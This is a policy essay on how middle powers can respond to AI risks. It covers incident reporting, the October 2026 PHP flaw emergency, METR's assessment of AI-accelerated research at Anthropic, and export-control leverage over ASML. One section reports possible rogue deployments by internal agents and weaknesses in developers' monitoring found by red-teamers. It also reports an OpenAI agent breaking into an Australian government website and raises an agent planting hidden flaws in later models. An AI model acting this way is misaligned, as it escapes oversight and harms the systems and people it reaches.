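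In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and tested them on ten cases. Under the criteria, five cases needed international coordination, two needed an alert, and three needed no response. The criteria worked well for a single severe event, such as a state-backed cyberattack, but less well for harm that built up through many smaller incidents. At its peak, xAI's Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised or otherwise non-consensual images an hour, and a reviewer who assessed one image at a time might never have raised an alarm. Another weakness is that the criteria called for no response to an alleged plot to make ricin, a poison, which Gomez and colleagues themselves label a near miss.

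EU rules require banks and other financial firms to add up small incidents that share a root cause. Adding them up matters more across borders. Suppose four governments each require a report when a fault affects more than 100,000 customers, one of the thresholds in those rules, and a faulty AI agent affects 30,000 in each country. Nobody has to report anything, although the total is 120,000. Only someone who sees all four countries' figures would notice, and Schwab and colleagues found no body with that job in any of the jurisdictions they studied. Even within the EU, reports go to different authorities, and none has a mandate to combine or publish them, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026).

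Some harms occur continually across many users rather than as separate incidents. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people at the time, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A rule that required a report whenever harm occurred would apply either every day or never. Gomez and colleagues suggest treating such cases as banks treat fraud, by measuring the normal rate and reporting abnormal rises. Developers would first have to count the same thing, which they do not do now.

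### What keeps a channel going

People report their mistakes more readily when the report cannot be used to punish them. International aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame. Since 1976, pilots in the United States have been able to report errors in confidence to NASA, which removes their names and has no power over their licences. India plans a similar national database for AI incidents, with no threat of penalty.

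Aviation separates incident reporting from enforcement. The EU may find this hard to copy because its AI Office does both, and the two companies that briefed the Commission before going public may now face formal proceedings. Other developers could conclude that it is safer to disclose only what the law requires. Dropping the cases would be a bad response, since hacking a stranger's systems is more serious than a near miss. Most middle powers' safety institutes have no power to punish anyone, which makes them weak regulators but well suited to receiving reports of near misses, provided that serious incidents still go to an authority with enforcement powers.

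Computer emergency response teams, which warn organisations about cyberattacks, label each message with a colour that shows who may see it, from red for the named recipients only to clear for anyone. Notices about AI could carry the same labels, so that an institute in Singapore would know when it received one whether it may tell Laos. Reporting quickly need not make reports less accurate. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies send a simple notice first and the full report once they have dealt with the emergency. They would also let companies submit anonymous or combined reports.

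Members also need a reason to keep contributing. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers should receive safety information from others only if they supply their own, and that commercially sensitive details should go only to governments. If states applied the first rule strictly, it would exclude countries with no developers or testers. But people in those countries can still be harmed, and a report from a Kenyan bank or a Thai hospital may be the first sign of a problem with a model. Counting such reports as contributions would keep the rule fair and make the shared record more complete.

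States can also set up a channel for sharing information and never use it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) therefore assesses states partly on whether they have published records of specific AI incidents that they received or handled since 2024. The governments behind the Call for Control and the Paris Call, which both promise to share news of serious incidents, could apply the same test to themselves.

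Regional groups could start with the computer emergency response teams they already have, such as ASEAN's in Singapore. India's national team already lists AI-assisted attacks among the events that organisations should report within six hours. But these teams were set up to handle cybersecurity incidents. AI agents that swap messages on a forgotten wiki may cause no data breach or loss of service, so organisations would not think to report that kind of behaviour until the teams added it to their lists.

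## Which risks can partners reduce at home, and which begin before release?

A government that receives a warning still has to act on it, and it can do much of this without a developer's consent. It can repair software quickly, protect hospitals and power grids, make fraud harder to complete, and prepare for the loss of a model it relies on. These measures do much less to reduce dangers that begin inside a developer, while a model is still in training or available only to the company's staff.

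### The PHP emergency

National cyber agencies faced a hard test in October 2026, when details of two critical flaws leaked in PHP, a programming language used by up to 70% of websites. Researchers at the security companies Wiz and Calif had found the flaws with OpenAI's Codex security team, according to IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide*. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that AI models did part of the searching.

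Both flaws were in how PHP handled memory. If it ran out of memory partway through a request, its clean-up routine could treat half-finished data as valid. It could also keep using memory it had already freed, which a later request could exploit. Either flaw could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. Website owners could not prevent this by changing their own code, so they had to install a new version of PHP.

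ExecutiveGov's *NSA, CISA Urge Immediate Patching of PHP2Shell Flaws* reports that the maintainers gave the patches to Linux distributors and support companies in advance. On 20 October someone leaked the technical details, and a working attack tool appeared online. The maintainers released the patches on 21 October, a day earlier than planned.

Attackers were faster. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the hours before the public announcement. It saw tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and then millions, according to ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*. One attacker can make thousands of attempts, so these figures are a poor guide to how many servers were compromised. The security firm Patchstack confirmed several cases of exploitation.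 The American cyber agency CISA, which had seen none on 21 October, listed the flaws as exploited on 26 October and gave federal agencies three more days to install the patches.

Many organisations were running versions of PHP too old to receive normal updates. The search service Shodan found about 884,000 machines running them exposed to the internet. The maintainers made emergency fixes for some of these versions, but not for 7.3 or earlier.

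Governments and companies in many countries took websites offline while they patched. Any country can do this without help, but a benefits office that closes its website causes some of the disruption an attacker might have wanted.

There is some evidence that national agencies coordinated. NDTV Profit's *PHP Vulnerability* reports that the FBI's alert referred readers to an advisory from CERT-EU, the emergency team for EU institutions. Business Today's *Critical PHP vulnerabilities* reports that India's team also published a notice, and *NACSA Urges Local Organisations To Immediately Patch Internet-Facing PHP Systems* (2026) describes one from Malaysia's. British, American and Malaysian officials advised organisations that could not patch at once to go offline. They may have drawn the same conclusion separately from the maintainers' notice, and the published warnings do not show whether the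 agencies consulted each other first.

### Which defences are worth sharing?

A fix to widely used software such as PHP protects every country that installs it, so partners have a good reason to look for flaws together. Two governments that examine the same program separately will find many of the same flaws and pay twice for the work. Each also has a reason to wait for someone else to pay. Each country must still install the fixes itself, because its partners cannot update its servers.

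The case for telling only the maintainers about a flaw until they have repaired it grows stronger with the number of partners. If each of *n* recipients has the same independent chance *p* of leaking a secret, then

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each recipient had a 1% chance of causing a leak (an invented figure), the chance of a leak would be 18% with 20 recipients and 87% with 200. Giving all the national teams the finished repair at the same time is safer.

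Screening DNA orders depends even more on other countries. A company that makes DNA to order can compare each request with the genetic sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is. This hinders someone who has learned from a model how to make a virus but still has to buy the material. However, a customer whom one supplier refuses can try another abroad, or split the order so that no supplier sees the whole sequence. Screening in one country alone therefore mostly shifts these orders elsewhere. Common rules would close more of the gaps, particularly if suppliers told each other which orders they had refused as suspicious.

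Partners can only partly reduce fraud through controls at home. Narayan (2026) told the British Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that criminals already use deepfakes to take people's money. A bank can delay an unusual payment and call the customer on a number it already holds, which works even if nobody can tell that a voice is synthetic. But once the money has left the country, only the receiving bank can freeze it. Countries that have linked their instant payment systems, as most of ASEAN has, therefore gain most from a shared procedure for freezing payments.

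Planning for the loss of a model is mostly a local task. A hospital needs a second model that can do the same work, and its staff need to have practised switching to it. Another American model may be a poor choice, because an export order like the one in June could remove both at once. An open-weight model on the hospital's own computers is less exposed to such an order. Partners can share the cost of testing which open models are good enough, including in their own languages. Chatham House doubts that a close relationship with a superpower could replace a backup, since it does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis.

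### Britain's measures and the lessons of 2017

Nine days before the PHP repairs came out, the British government announced measures for such emergencies. It would use frontier AI to look for weaknesses in government systems, set up a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, and consider changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the House of Lords. Narayan called a breach of the country's cyber defences "likely, if not inevitable", according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*.

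Officials had already used frontier AI in internal hackathons to find more than 400 flaws in public-sector software, which they then repaired. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that a central monitoring service had helped cut the time taken to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. Eight days would still be far too slow for a flaw like PHP's, but the figure covers all sorts of weaknesses, and officials presumably move faster in an emergency.

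On 24 October the government promised additional funding of £120 million for the AI Security Institute and £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats. The lab could shorten an outbreak, but it would not stop someone from starting one.

The legal measures are much less definite. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, complained that the October announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She also pointed out that a duty to report incidents might fall only on operators of essential services, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

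In 2017, a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, spread quickly, disrupting hospitals across England and hitting more than 200,000 systems worldwide before a researcher found a way to switch it off. Microsoft had published a fix two months earlier. Weeks after the worm struck, malicious code linked to Russia did even more damage to companies and governments. Chatham House concludes from these crises that countries need a credible technical authority, trustworthy information, and private channels between states and companies.

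In October 2026 the PHP maintainers were the technical authority, and agencies around the world passed on their advice. The attempt at secrecy failed because attackers had the details of the flaw before most defenders had the patch.

Chatham House wants the Network of safety institutes to share information about threats during a crisis and support rapid response teams that can cross borders. It suggests Switzerland, Singapore and the UK as places for confidential talks. Cross-border teams would be most useful when an attack hits one country hard. During the PHP emergency, every country needed its specialists at home, so few would have had any to lend. The Network's members work mainly on testing models, so the emergency response teams may be better placed to run operations.

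### Dangers inside the developer

None of this work applies to a model that only its developer can use. An employee or an intruder could misuse an unreleased model whose safeguards are off. A model could also escape control without anyone's help. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use in their own work. The study was based on internal models and information from these companies. METR concluded that such agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge.

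Developers monitor their agents, but the monitoring has weaknesses. According to METR's *Updates*, researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found new vulnerabilities. METR had found several in Anthropic's systems earlier in the year.

If an AI agent attacks computers outside the company that developed it, a country with good cyber defences can block the attack or limit the damage. This danger is real for middle powers, as an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health statistics website this year. But an agent might also interfere with its developer's own research, for example by planting a hidden flaw in the next model. Foreign agencies would have nothing to detect until that model was released, and the flaw may be undetectable even after release.

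Theft of a model's weights presents a similar difficulty, because a thief can use the model as freely as if it were open-weight. The developer has to prevent the theft, and middle powers can help directly only if the weights are stored in a data centre in their territory. They can also prepare for attacks that use the stolen model, mostly by fixing weaknesses they should be fixing anyway.

Preventing theft also conflicts with giving outsiders more access, because every evaluator with deep access is another target. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public models, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An institute that asks for a developer's weights would need much better protection.

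### What METR could see

The use of AI to speed up AI research is the hardest of these dangers to observe. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that its Claude models can match or beat skilled people at running well-specified experiments, but are still much weaker at choosing which goals to pursue. If they improved at this, a developer might build more capable models faster than anyone could test or prepare for them.

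On 5 November 2026 METR published an assessment of how far this had gone at Anthropic. Over 11 weeks, its researchers had studied internal data and held about 15 interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, an estimate they considered very uncertain. They gave little weight to Anthropic's staff polls, in which employees using the best internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times normal.

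Outsiders could have missed much of this. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that the assessment included three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October. The company had published an estimate of 1.7 times that excluded its newest internal models, compared with METR's 1.9 on the same index. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, argues that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have seen a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. A safety institute that tests each model shortly before release would have the same problem.

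Anthropic's own reporting did not fill the gap. In its August risk report, the company said that AI was not yet doubling the speed of research, according to Benzinga (2026), though it had become less confident of this. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR, which had also read a private version, found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

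METR's full assessment ran to about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the version readers saw, including METR's analysis of what might slow progress down. METR could reveal that redactions existed and whether a conclusion depended on them. It conceded that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

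Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a fair reason not to publish the details, but a weaker one for withholding them from a few officials with security clearance. The EU could try to demand such evidence if the AI Act covers unreleased models.

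The acceleration also gives defenders at home less time. If a government needs a year to replace its oldest computer systems, Anthropic's models would improve in that year by as much as they used to in two, on METR's central estimate (the range is 1.3 to 3 years). METR's index may overstate the change because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and the estimate describes only one developer.

### Who decides when to slow down?

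Anthropic's recent delay shows how little say other countries have over that pace. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January. It wanted to improve its alignment work and the security of its weights. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones, although safety and security research can go ahead.

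Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software developer's critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will be able to confirm the new one. Anthropic also decides when its preparations are good enough. The blogger accepts that something was postponed, because the company had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in a securities filing on 26 October, and a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

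The six-week delay could still help middle powers by giving every country more time to prepare for the next model, and stronger security makes theft less likely. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, also quotes Amodei's claim that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. But no middle power could have required the delay, and none can extend it if its hospitals are not ready in January.

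| Risk | Does home defence lower the likelihood? | Does it limit the damage? | What partners can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack through a software flaw | Yes, if the repair arrives first | Yes, with backups and isolated systems | Joint searches of shared software, early warnings |
| Fraud with a cloned voice | Yes | Yes, if a bank freezes the money in time | Freezing payments that have crossed a border |
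| A pathogen made with a model's help | A little, and more if suppliers abroad also screen orders | Yes, through early detection | Common screening rules, outbreak data |
| Sudden loss of a model | No | Yes, with a tested replacement | Shared tests of open-weight models |
| Misuse or loss of control inside a developer | No | Only if the harm reaches outside systems | Warnings of attacks by the same model |
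| Theft of weights | Only at data centres on home soil | Partly, against later attacks | Security standards for those data centres |
| AI research speeding up AI research | No | No | Very little at home |

### Does resilience distract from prevention?

A minister who announces a new laboratory and a patching programme can appear to have dealt with AI risk while developers carry on as before. Polo's criticism of the British measures suggests this. Resilience might even weaken a developer's reasons for caution, if others pay to absorb the harm its models cause. Resilience also does little to reduce the last three risks in the table.

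At the press conference on the October measures, someone asked Narayan whether domestic safeguards were futile without closer alignment with the United States. He replied that Britain had to work internationally, but that national measures were "an important part of the toolkit". Britain controls those measures itself. No treaty or cautious developer can recall an open-weight model that criminals have already downloaded, and the PHP flaws would have needed repair even if every developer had behaved perfectly. Chatham House likewise thinks that middle powers cannot prevent an AI cyber crisis by regulating in advance.

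The two aims compete less for money than the objection suggests, because more than half of the £220 million that Britain promised for the institute and the new lab goes to the institute, which tests models before release. They compete more for ministers' attention and for space in legislation. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could serve both aims, depending on who must report serious incidents and near misses. If only hospitals and utilities must, officials will hear about a dangerous model after it has reached those services. Requiring developers to report could alert officials while the company can still hold the model back, although Britain would struggle to enforce this against an American company for something that happened in California.

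## Can middle powers gain a hold over development itself?

Britain could order a developer in California to report incidents, but it has little leverage over the company beyond access to the British market. A middle power might have more say over training and release if it controlled something developers need, or if it had a frontier developer of its own. The best-known asset of the first kind is in the Netherlands, where ASML builds the only machines that can print the most advanced chips.

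### What developers need from other countries

Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with light, and shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. ASML makes about 70 extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines a year, which use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Its older deep ultraviolet machines use 193 nanometres, and Japan's Nikon is the only other company that makes the best machines of that kind. Dylan explains in *Challenges to Chokepoints* why nobody has copied EUV. A laser heats droplets of tin to 220,000 degrees, 50,000 times a second, and the light they give off travels through a vacuum between mirrors that only Germany's Zeiss can make. Canon has spent years on a rival method that stamps patterns onto silicon, but the stamps wear out.

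| What developers need | Who supplies it | Time to replace it | Who could stop a state from using it as leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML, 100% | Many years; no rival method is ready | The United States, through parts, licences and export rules |
| Chip chemicals and equipment | Japanese companies lead in several products | A few years for some chemicals, longer for equipment | The United States, through export rules |
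| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | Mostly South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung; America's Micron makes much of the rest | Years, because rivals must build factories | The United States, through export rules |
| Electricity and data-centre sites | Many countries; none dominates | As long as it takes to build elsewhere | The United States, which licenses the chips inside |
| Capital | Japanese and Gulf investors, among many | Short while other investors are keen | The investors themselves |
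| Talent | Many countries | Short, because people can move | The people themselves |

A country can lose such an asset by using it. When Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea responded by building up its own producers (Liu 2026, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*). The Western lead over China may also be shrinking. According to CEPA's *From Washington to Veldhoven*, several participants in a policy discussion thought China was closer to two years than ten behind the United States in chipmaking equipment.

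Energy could give middle powers more leverage than any other input to AI, according to Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), which considers it plausible that energy will be the main bottleneck by 2030. Canada, Sweden and Finland have cool climates that make data centres cheaper to run, and the Gulf states have cheap fuel. But a developer that dislikes Finland's conditions can negotiate with Sweden instead, so these countries have more leverage as a group than any of them has alone.

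Money and people are even harder for a government to use. Sacra's *$100B sovereign AI boom*, an investor research note, puts Japanese investment in OpenAI at $41 billion for an 11% stake. But an 11% shareholder cannot normally decide when a company releases a model, and the investor is a private company with its own interests. Britain trained many of the people who built DeepMind, then let Google buy it in 2014 for around $500 million.

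### How American rules apply to Dutch machines

A Dutch company may need US permission to sell a machine built in the Netherlands to a Chinese customer. Under the American "de minimis" rule, a foreign product needs a US licence if controlled American parts exceed a certain share of its value, usually 25%. If a machine costs €60 million and contains €6 million of such parts, their share is 10%, so the machine is exempt under the 25% threshold. But the US Commerce Department can set the threshold at zero for a particular type of machine, so that even one such part triggers the licence requirement. The foreign direct product rule also covers goods made abroad with American technology or software, even if they contain no American parts.

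ASML could hardly avoid either rule. The light source for its EUV machines comes from a subsidiary in San Diego, it makes those machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, and its products depend on chips that American companies designed.

The United States has used this position repeatedly. The Dutch blocked EUV sales to China in 2019 under American pressure, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). In October 2022 the United States restricted its own companies' sales of chipmaking equipment and asked allies to follow. President Biden raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, in January 2023, and the two governments reached an unpublished deal that month. In June the Netherlands announced that ASML would need licences to export its best deep ultraviolet machines, but let the company keep shipping them until January 2024.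 ASML reportedly sent China 21 machines in October 2023 and 16 in November. American officials complained, and the Dutch government revoked some of the licences.

Meanwhile, the United States had used the zero threshold to control some older ASML machines that the Dutch rules did not cover. In September 2024 the Netherlands adopted an equivalent rule, and the American one no longer applied. The Dutch government regained the right to issue the licences by agreeing to the policy the United States wanted.

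Dylan, who previously led policy work at the UK's AI Security Institute, interviewed senior former American and Dutch officials to find out whether ASML had given the Dutch any bargaining power. Some evidence suggests it had. The Americans accepted losses for their own companies first, partly to win Dutch support, and waited a long time before overriding Dutch law. But no former American official gave fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for waiting. They mentioned the value of alliances and the risk that foreign companies would redesign their products to avoid American parts. Several wished they had moved faster. Former officials may understate how much an ally worried them, but their account fits the outcome, since the Netherlands ended up with controls it would not have adopted so soon on its own.

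Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) say ASML gives Europe "great leverage" in semiconductor supply chains. This is true in the sense that if ASML halted deliveries of its EUV machines, the American chip industry would be badly hurt. But a halt would also wreck ASML, and Washington could retaliate through finance or defence.

Japan followed a similar path. It took part in the talks of early 2023 and began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July. Japanese ministers said they were not targeting any particular country, but the timing and the list matched what Washington had been asking for. The 2019 restrictions on South Korea were Japan's own decision, so Japan can use its position independently, at least against another middle power.

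The next dispute, already under way, is over the MATCH Act, a bipartisan American bill that would extend the controls to more machines and to repairs and software updates at designated Chinese factories. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Senate version allows 150 days for diplomacy, with a possible extension of 90. If allies have not adopted comparable limits by then, the Commerce Department could have to impose American ones. According to IO+, up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. The Dutch government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026), and its foreign minister said on 25 November that he was working to stop it from passing. The bill's sponsors expected Congress to include it in the annual defence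 act.

### Has anyone traded supplies for safety?

No state is publicly known to have obtained a promise about how a developer trains, tests or releases a model in return for machines, memory, power or money. The Netherlands had an opportunity to try. It signed the Call for Control in September and the Paris Call on 9 November, and by 18 November it was publicly opposing the MATCH Act. In public, at least, it defended ASML's sales and its own right to set export policy without connecting either to the safety of the models that ASML's machines make possible.

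Other states have bargained for access. The United Arab Emirates offered capital, energy and sites, and Chatham House reports that it gained advanced models and a place in Stargate, an American data-centre programme. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) gives similar advice to other countries. The article sketches four futures, depending on how fast frontier models improve and how far they stay ahead of cheaper ones. In almost all of them, controlling part of the supply chain helps a country avoid being cut off. It helps most when progress is fast and the gap is wide, because Washington then has the strongest reasons to restrict its best models.

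Pax Silica, the main supply-chain alliance, is not meant to promote model safety either. It has 24 signatories, and its founder, the State Department official Jacob Helberg, says the American goal is to make the country "the arsenal of AI", according to Mother Jones' *Tech Bros and the Trump administration are building an AI empire* (2026). On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and the UK, signed a declaration on economic security. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) lists five proposed working groups. One covers "security and resilience", which might allow for model testing, but the declaration's stated aim is to protect technology and infrastructure from hostile states.

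Members of Pax Silica may find it hard to organise separately. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, which said that a country could not combine membership with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. The likely target was China's new AI organisation, but the wording could also cover an alliance of middle powers. It is not publicly known whether the department sent the letter.

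Chipmaking machines are also a clumsy tool for influencing an AI developer. ASML sells them to chipmakers such as Taiwan's TSMC, not to Anthropic or OpenAI, so halting sales would hurt careful and careless developers alike, along with companies that make phones and cars. It would also work slowly, because factories would keep using the machines they have, and the shortage of new chips might not affect training for a year or more. Withdrawing maintenance would take effect sooner but would be just as indiscriminate.

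A data-centre permit is easier to target at a particular developer. Norway, for example, could connect one developer's new site to the grid on condition that Norwegian evaluators may test its models before release. The developer would probably agree if that cost less than building in Sweden. It would go elsewhere if Norway asked it to delay its main product, unless neighbouring countries all made the same demand.

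Dylan sets a demanding standard for real leverage. The stronger country must be unable to find a substitute quickly, it must lose more than the country making the threat, and the weaker side must survive retaliation long enough. ASML meets the first condition but not clearly the other two.

Middle powers might gain leverage by pooling their strengths. In the blog post *The Future's Not Set*, guywj proposes a coalition that would combine Dutch lithography, Korean memory, Japanese equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British expertise. If Washington punished one member, the others could respond. European governments did something like this when Trump threatened to take Greenland. Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order* recounts that he backed down after the governments said they were ready to enact trade measures and markets reacted badly. But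 an ally's territory was at stake, and it is hard to imagine South Korea risking its chip exports over how a Californian company tests a model. The proposed coalition would also bargain for access, and Brookings advises against using supply positions as pressure at all, because that would invite a confrontation.

### Building models together

A country that makes its own frontier models does not have to bargain for access to someone else's. ECFR wants its club of middle powers to begin with joint research into new methods, including AI for robots, hoping for a breakthrough that would make frontier models cheaper to build. Members would then share computing, with the EU opening its planned gigafactories to partners that contributed money and offered time on their own machines. ECFR thinks this could become the foundation for a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that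 many governments fund together.

In *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan prefer the example of Airbus, which European governments created in the 1970s to compete with America's Boeing. The international laboratory they propose would train a family of base models and give them away. Companies such as Mistral and Cohere would no longer need to train their own from scratch, and could move up to 70% of that budget into adapting the shared models and bringing them to users.

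Taylor and Tan's working example is Apertus, an open model built in Switzerland. When someone sends it a question, the answer may come from a computer in Switzerland, Austria, Norway, Singapore or Australia, because public and private centres in those countries have pooled their capacity. They share the work of running the model, which is much easier to divide than training. The largest version has 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter for each token:

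6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6 × 10^24 operations.

That is about a third of the estimate for Mistral's Large 4 and a sixteenth of California's threshold for a frontier developer. Apertus shows that institutions in several countries can operate a model together, but a joint frontier model would be a very different project.

Anton Leicht, who had earlier defined AI middle powers by their wealth, estimated in an interview with Reed recorded on 19 June 2026 that this would cost about $500 billion over four years and require some 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips.

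| Project | Chips | Share of Leicht's 3 million |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's Large 4 | 4,000 | 0.1% |
| Noetra, a Japanese project for robots and industry | about 27,500 | 0.9% |
| Seven EU gigafactories, at 100,000 chips each | 700,000 | 23% |

The comparison is rough, because Noetra will use a newer and faster generation of chips and the gigafactories will have many users. The money is less of an obstacle than it looks. Spread evenly over four years, $500 billion is $125 billion a year, or about 18% of what five American companies may spend on capital projects in 2026. Leicht thinks Europe, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia could afford it together. But he also expects the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, which would bring it to $600 billion by mid-December 2026.

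He doubts that it will happen. Finance ministries would have to borrow for a venture with no clear customers, and Washington could obstruct it by raising tariffs, reducing intelligence sharing or refusing to license the chips. Washington could also cut off American coding agents, which now do much of the work of building models, and the project's engineers would then fall further behind each month. The partners would therefore need bargaining power over the United States before they could start, so building models jointly would not get around the weakness of ASML's position.

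### Another developer, or another competitor?

If middle powers funded a frontier developer in Europe or Asia, their laws would govern how it trained its models and used them internally. Their safety institutes could examine a model from the start of training, and scientists could publish what they learned about controlling it. Officials who had overseen such a project would also be harder for American developers to mislead. Middle powers would have few other ways to gain such direct knowledge.

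But the project might make the race worse. A new laboratory that started years behind and cost its sponsors $500 billion would be under great pressure to catch up, and its rivals would have one more reason not to pause. The size of this effect depends on how close the laboratory came to the leaders. If its model were a year behind, the leaders would hardly change their plans, but the sponsors would still have a fallback and a model to study. If it caught up, the sponsors would gain a say in the pace of development, but every other developer would have a reason to speed up.

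The plans themselves are not very reassuring. ECFR would put off governance until after the partners had begun building. Taylor and Tan would publish base models and leave later training to others, even though developers usually use that training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. This does little harm with a model like Apertus, but publishing a frontier model would give everyone a dangerous ability that no government could take back.

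A joint project could reduce these risks if its members agreed at the outset which tests the model must pass, who could stop training, and when to withhold the weights. These terms would be easier to settle before anyone had spent the money.

### Leicht's case for putting national interests first

Leicht's main objection in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026) is to safety campaigners' priorities. He accuses them of treating middle powers mainly as a way to influence American and Chinese developers. He counts market regulation as an example, because a rule that requires a developer to change its training is a rule about development, whatever its legal form.

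He argues first that the approach was always unlikely to succeed. He concedes that the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice is well made, but expects any rule that seriously troubled a developer to fail, because the company would ask Washington for help. He also doubts that the chapter adds much transparency beyond what California's law provides. He sees no prospect of the US agreeing at the UN to limits written by other countries.

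He then argues that conditions have worsened. Rules that use a home market to change behaviour abroad work best when specialists negotiate them quietly and companies adapt before politicians notice. The EU's privacy law had that advantage. AI is now a leading political issue, and the American government watches for foreign rules that affect its companies.

The third step is that trying to influence development anyway does harm. American opponents can dismiss safety measures as European imports. When campaigners ask their own governments to use scarce influence on a global cause, ministers stop listening to them on other subjects. The movement also has too few skilled people and too little money to pursue both aims.

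Finally, Leicht argues that a middle power has its own reasons to do a great deal of safety work. It needs defences against AI-assisted crime and terrorism. It needs an economy that can survive if American companies take over much of its white-collar work, because it cannot tax their profits to support the people who lose their jobs. It also needs to stay stable enough not to start or invite a war as AI shifts the balance of power. Leicht sees "a potential door back" to influence over development, but only for countries that first become strong.

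Leicht's advice on how to become strong has varied. In February, Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, urged middle powers to compete at adapting frontier AI to their own economies and governments. After the American order against Anthropic in June, Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, took up the case for a sovereign frontier model. According to the summary in ASPI's *New Stop the World episode*, by August he was telling Australians that hosting data centres would secure their access to American models. All three proposals put access and economic weight before any attempt to change how developers work.

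### What his critics answer

Schwab and colleagues reply that the twenty jurisdictions they studied have "already made the pivot" that Leicht recommends. Most of the provisions in those jurisdictions concern how public bodies, banks and online platforms use AI. Even among the provisions on risk assessment, 46% assign it to a public authority. The reply is a good answer to the suggestion that middle powers are wasting their influence on regulating American developers, since hardly any have tried, but it does not show that trying would work. Leicht was also criticising campaigners more than governments, and the figures are weak evidence of what campaigners ask for.

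Schwab and colleagues do disagree with him about what should come next. They think middle powers could build the machinery that international agreements need, starting by giving their evaluation bodies the authority to act on their findings. A government can do that by changing its own institute's mandate, which requires no leverage over Washington.

Events since January suggest that European rules may add more than Leicht thought. OpenAI and Anthropic answered the Commission's questions about the summer's break-ins, while a Californian official thought state law did not require a report of the Hugging Face attack. Leicht's central prediction, that enforcement would fail once it became a real burden, is still untested.

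In October, Caffarra's *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026) attacked Leicht's later plan to combine Europe's industrial data and expertise with American frontier models. Caffarra thinks this would leave Europe's strongest industries captive to American companies. If so, European countries would lose their chance to regain influence, because a country that depends more on a developer each year finds it harder to make demands of that developer.

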